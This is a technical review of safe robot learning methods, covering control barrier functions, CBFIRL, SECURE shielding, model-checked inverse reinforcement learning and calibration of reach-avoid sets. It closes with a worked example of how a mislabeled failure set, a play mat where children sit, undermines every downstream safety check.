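A control barrier function can check an action by looking only one step ahead. It is a function $b$ that is non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For every state with $b(s) \ge 0$, the next state must also satisfy

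$$\frac{b(s') - b(s)}{\Delta t} + \kappa\, b(s) \ge 0,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Rearranged, the condition is $b(s') \ge (1-\kappa\Delta t)\,b(s)$. If $\kappa\Delta t = 0.1$, $b$ can lose at most a tenth of its value per step, so it never becomes negative. The robot can approach danger only at a decreasing rate.

*Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function* (Yang, Chen and Gombolay, 2022) introduced CBFIRL, which learns $b$ as a neural network. Demonstrations provide the safe states. Because collecting real collisions is dangerous, the negative examples are states close to an obstacle, which a robot would have to pass through before hitting it. CBFIRL penalises the policy for breaking the barrier condition during training, but nothing checks the policy's actions after training. The collision rate fell in all three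 simulated tests, from 58% to 49%, from 100% to 80%, and from 61% to 31%, while success rates stayed similar.

*Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, which uses the barrier as a shield instead. SECURE samples actions from the learned policy, keeps those that meet the barrier condition and averages them, so the result still reflects the policy's learned behavior. If the average doesn't meet the condition, SECURE uses the nearest sampled action that does. If too few actions meet it, SECURE samples more widely.

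The table compares SECURE with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to behave so much like the demonstrator that a classifier can't tell them apart:

| Task | Dangerous runs: without shield, with shield | Successful runs: without shield, with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Car among 16 moving cars | 75.4%, 4.2% | 46.8%, 49.2% |
| Arm pushing a top-heavy block | 31.3%, 0% | 52.9%, 96.6% |
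| Real arm cutting food near a person | 100%, 0% | 80%, 90% |

In the car task, 77.7% of runs were still dangerous when the barrier and the policy were trained together without the shield, so the shield's check during operation seems to matter. The real arm had no dangerous runs, but it was tested only ten times, so the true rate of dangerous runs could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

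The barrier condition protects the robot only if some available action always satisfies it. SECURE trains the network to give the right sign to safe and near-dangerous states, but this doesn't ensure that such an action exists. Suppose the car from the earlier example is travelling at 10 m/s, 10.5 metres from a wall, with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s². It needs 10 metres to stop, so it can still avoid the wall. Suppose also that $b$ is the distance to the wall, steps last 0.1 seconds and $\kappa\Delta t = 0.1$. If the car keeps its speed for one step, $b$ falls from 10.5 to 9.5, which passes the check because the lowest permitted value is 9.45. The car still needs 10 metres to stop but now has only 9.5, so it can no longer avoid the wall, and even full braking fails the next check. A good barrier must therefore depend on speed. In the car task, near-dangerous states were chosen by distance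 alone, so the labels did little to teach the network this dependence.

Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of poor labels. When safe states outnumbered near-dangerous ones by more than two to one in the car task, or four to one in the block task, the barrier became too permissive. Yet they report strong performance even with 50% of the labels flipped, which is strange because labels flipped at random half the time contain no information about safety. Either the flips weren't random or these tasks are a weak test of the barrier. Yang and colleagues describe SECURE's assurances as empirical, not absolute, and the method also needs a model that predicts the next state.

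### Checking a policy before using it

If the model of the task is small enough, a program can check a whole policy in advance. Zhou and Li build this check into reward inference and used it to find the unsafe trajectories for their grid example. A model checker calculates the probability that the current policy enters an unsafe state within a set number of steps. If this probability exceeds the limit, the checker returns a counterexample, a set of unsafe trajectories whose combined probability is above the limit.

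The learner then looks for reward weights $w$ that make

$$k\,w\cdot(\mu_E - \mu_\pi) + (1-k)\,w\cdot(\mu_{\pi'} - \mu_{\text{cex}})$$

as large as possible in the worst case. Here $\mu_E$, $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{cex}}$ are the feature expectations of the expert, a safe policy found so far and a counterexample, and $\pi'$ is also one of the safe policies. The number $k$ starts at 1, which means pure imitation. It falls while new policies fail the check and returns to 1 when one passes. If the learner starts with a safe policy, the final policy is guaranteed to meet the limit and to match the expert at least as well as the starting policy did.

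Tighter limits can make a policy less useful. In a task where a cart balances a pole for up to 200 steps, the results were:

| Limit on unsafe probability | Calculated unsafe probability | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 165 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible policy | 0% | 8 |

In another task, a car had to climb a hill without speeding near either edge. Its probability of unsafe behavior was 4.9%, below the 20% limit, but it never reached the top in time. The requirement covered only safety, although the same logical language can express "stay safe until you reach the goal". The models for both tasks were estimated from sampled data, so the guarantee applies to those models and not necessarily to the real systems.

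### Calibrating a learned set

When a model is too large to check completely, engineers can test a learned reach-avoid set on a sample of states. In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of tests by choosing states near the boundary of the set, where mistakes are most likely. They run the policy from each chosen state, record whether it succeeds and update the set.

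Choosing the tests adaptively breaks the usual statistical assumption that samples are independent. The method therefore keeps a separate group of randomly chosen states with known outcomes, which shows how well the selection rule predicts the real errors. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\text{share of misclassified states} \le \bar\varepsilon + \alpha + \varepsilon_\alpha\big] \ge 1 - \beta - \delta.$$

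The term $\bar\varepsilon$ depends on how many states the method had to add, and $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon_\alpha$ are the tolerances for the selection rule. The experiments use $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, so the confidence is just under 90%.

The experiments used the drone race of Li, Lee and colleagues. The full state has 12 variables, but the team calibrated the set while varying only two, three or four of them, which gave error bounds of about 10%, 17% and 21%. Most of this came from the chosen tolerances, which account for 8 of the 10 percentage points with two variables. The two-variable case needed at most about 220 test runs. An older method with up to 1,000 runs reached bounds of 1% or less, but it limits only the share of accepted states that are unsafe, while the new method counts both kinds of mistake.

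A 10% bound on errors across all states can allow a higher error rate within the accepted set. If that set covers 30% of the states and every error is a false success, a third of the accepted states could be wrong. The bound also applies to states drawn evenly from the whole region, so a robot that spends its time near the boundary will meet errors more often. The theoretical bound is slightly too low because the method reuses the same separate group in every round, including to decide when to stop. Deglurkar and colleagues argue that the resulting dependence is weak.

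### Safety in training and in use

A method can produce a safe policy after thousands of crashes, or prevent crashes in training without guaranteeing anything about the final policy.

| Method | While learning | When the robot is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained learning | Violations occur while the price adjusts | Limits average cost, if training succeeded |
| Minimum-cost reach-avoid learning | Learns from failures, normally in a simulator | No check on individual actions |
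| Simulation-based shield | Can protect the learner if the shield already exists | Checks every action |
| CBFIRL | Discourages unsafe actions without blocking them | No check |
| SECURE | Needs near-dangerous examples but no real collisions | Checks every action |
| Model checking | Tries unsafe policies only inside the model | Relies on a check made in advance |
| Calibration | Test runs may fail, so they belong in a simulator | Limits the share of misclassified states |

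Hsu and colleagues suggest using a reach-avoid set to let another agent explore safely. They learned theirs in simulation, where failures were harmless. It makes sense for a robot among people to do the same, learning the fallback policy in a simulator and then using it as a shield during any further learning in the real world.

### How a labelling error reaches the guarantee

Suppose the only route to a robot's goal crosses a play mat where small children sit. The mat should be in the failure set. But the recorded robots crossed it when it was empty, and people labelled those runs as successes, so the learned failure set leaves it out.

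Suppose the target margin is 2 at the start, 1 on the mat and −1 at the goal. The failure margin is −1 at the start and the goal. It should be 0.5 on the mat, but the learned margin there is −0.5. The reach-avoid Bellman equation gives the start a value of 0.5 with the correct margin, so the robot shouldn't set off. With the learned margin, the value is −0.5 and the start counts as winnable.

The later checks all repeat the mistake:

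- Constrained learning records no cost on the mat, so it has no reason to raise the price.
- The shield simulates the crossing accurately, finds no violation and approves it.
- Calibration scores the test run with the same wrong margin, so the prediction appears correct.
- A model checker finds a zero probability of entering a state labelled unsafe.

The shield's false-success rate is still zero, but only when measured against the wrong failure set. A better simulator or more test runs wouldn't help. Simulation can reveal some missing labels, such as one at the top of a staircase, because a robot that falls down the stairs never reaches the goal, but it can't reveal harm that leaves the robot able to continue.

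If $F$ is the true failure set and $\hat F$ the learned one, then

$$P(\text{enter } F) \le P(\text{enter } \hat F) + P(\text{enter } F \text{ outside } \hat F).$$

The checks limit only the first term on the right. The second term depends on where the new policy goes, not on how much of the floor is mislabeled. If the mat covers 1% of the floor, a classifier that misses it can still be 99% accurate, but a robot looking for the shortest route may cross the mat on every run.

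Marking safe states as unsafe usually makes the robot less useful. If the learned set marks a safe corridor as unsafe, the robot takes a detour or doesn't move. The same can happen when engineers transfer a constraint from a less agile vehicle. A target set that is too large can be dangerous, however, because the objective doesn't account for anything that happens after the robot arrives.

To find a region missing from the learned set, someone has to judge outcomes without using that set, for example by watching runs that the shield approved and labeling them as successes or failures. If 300 independent runs under normal conditions contain no failures, the true failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. Those runs would have to include some with children on the mat, so the first ones should use dummies or a simulator.
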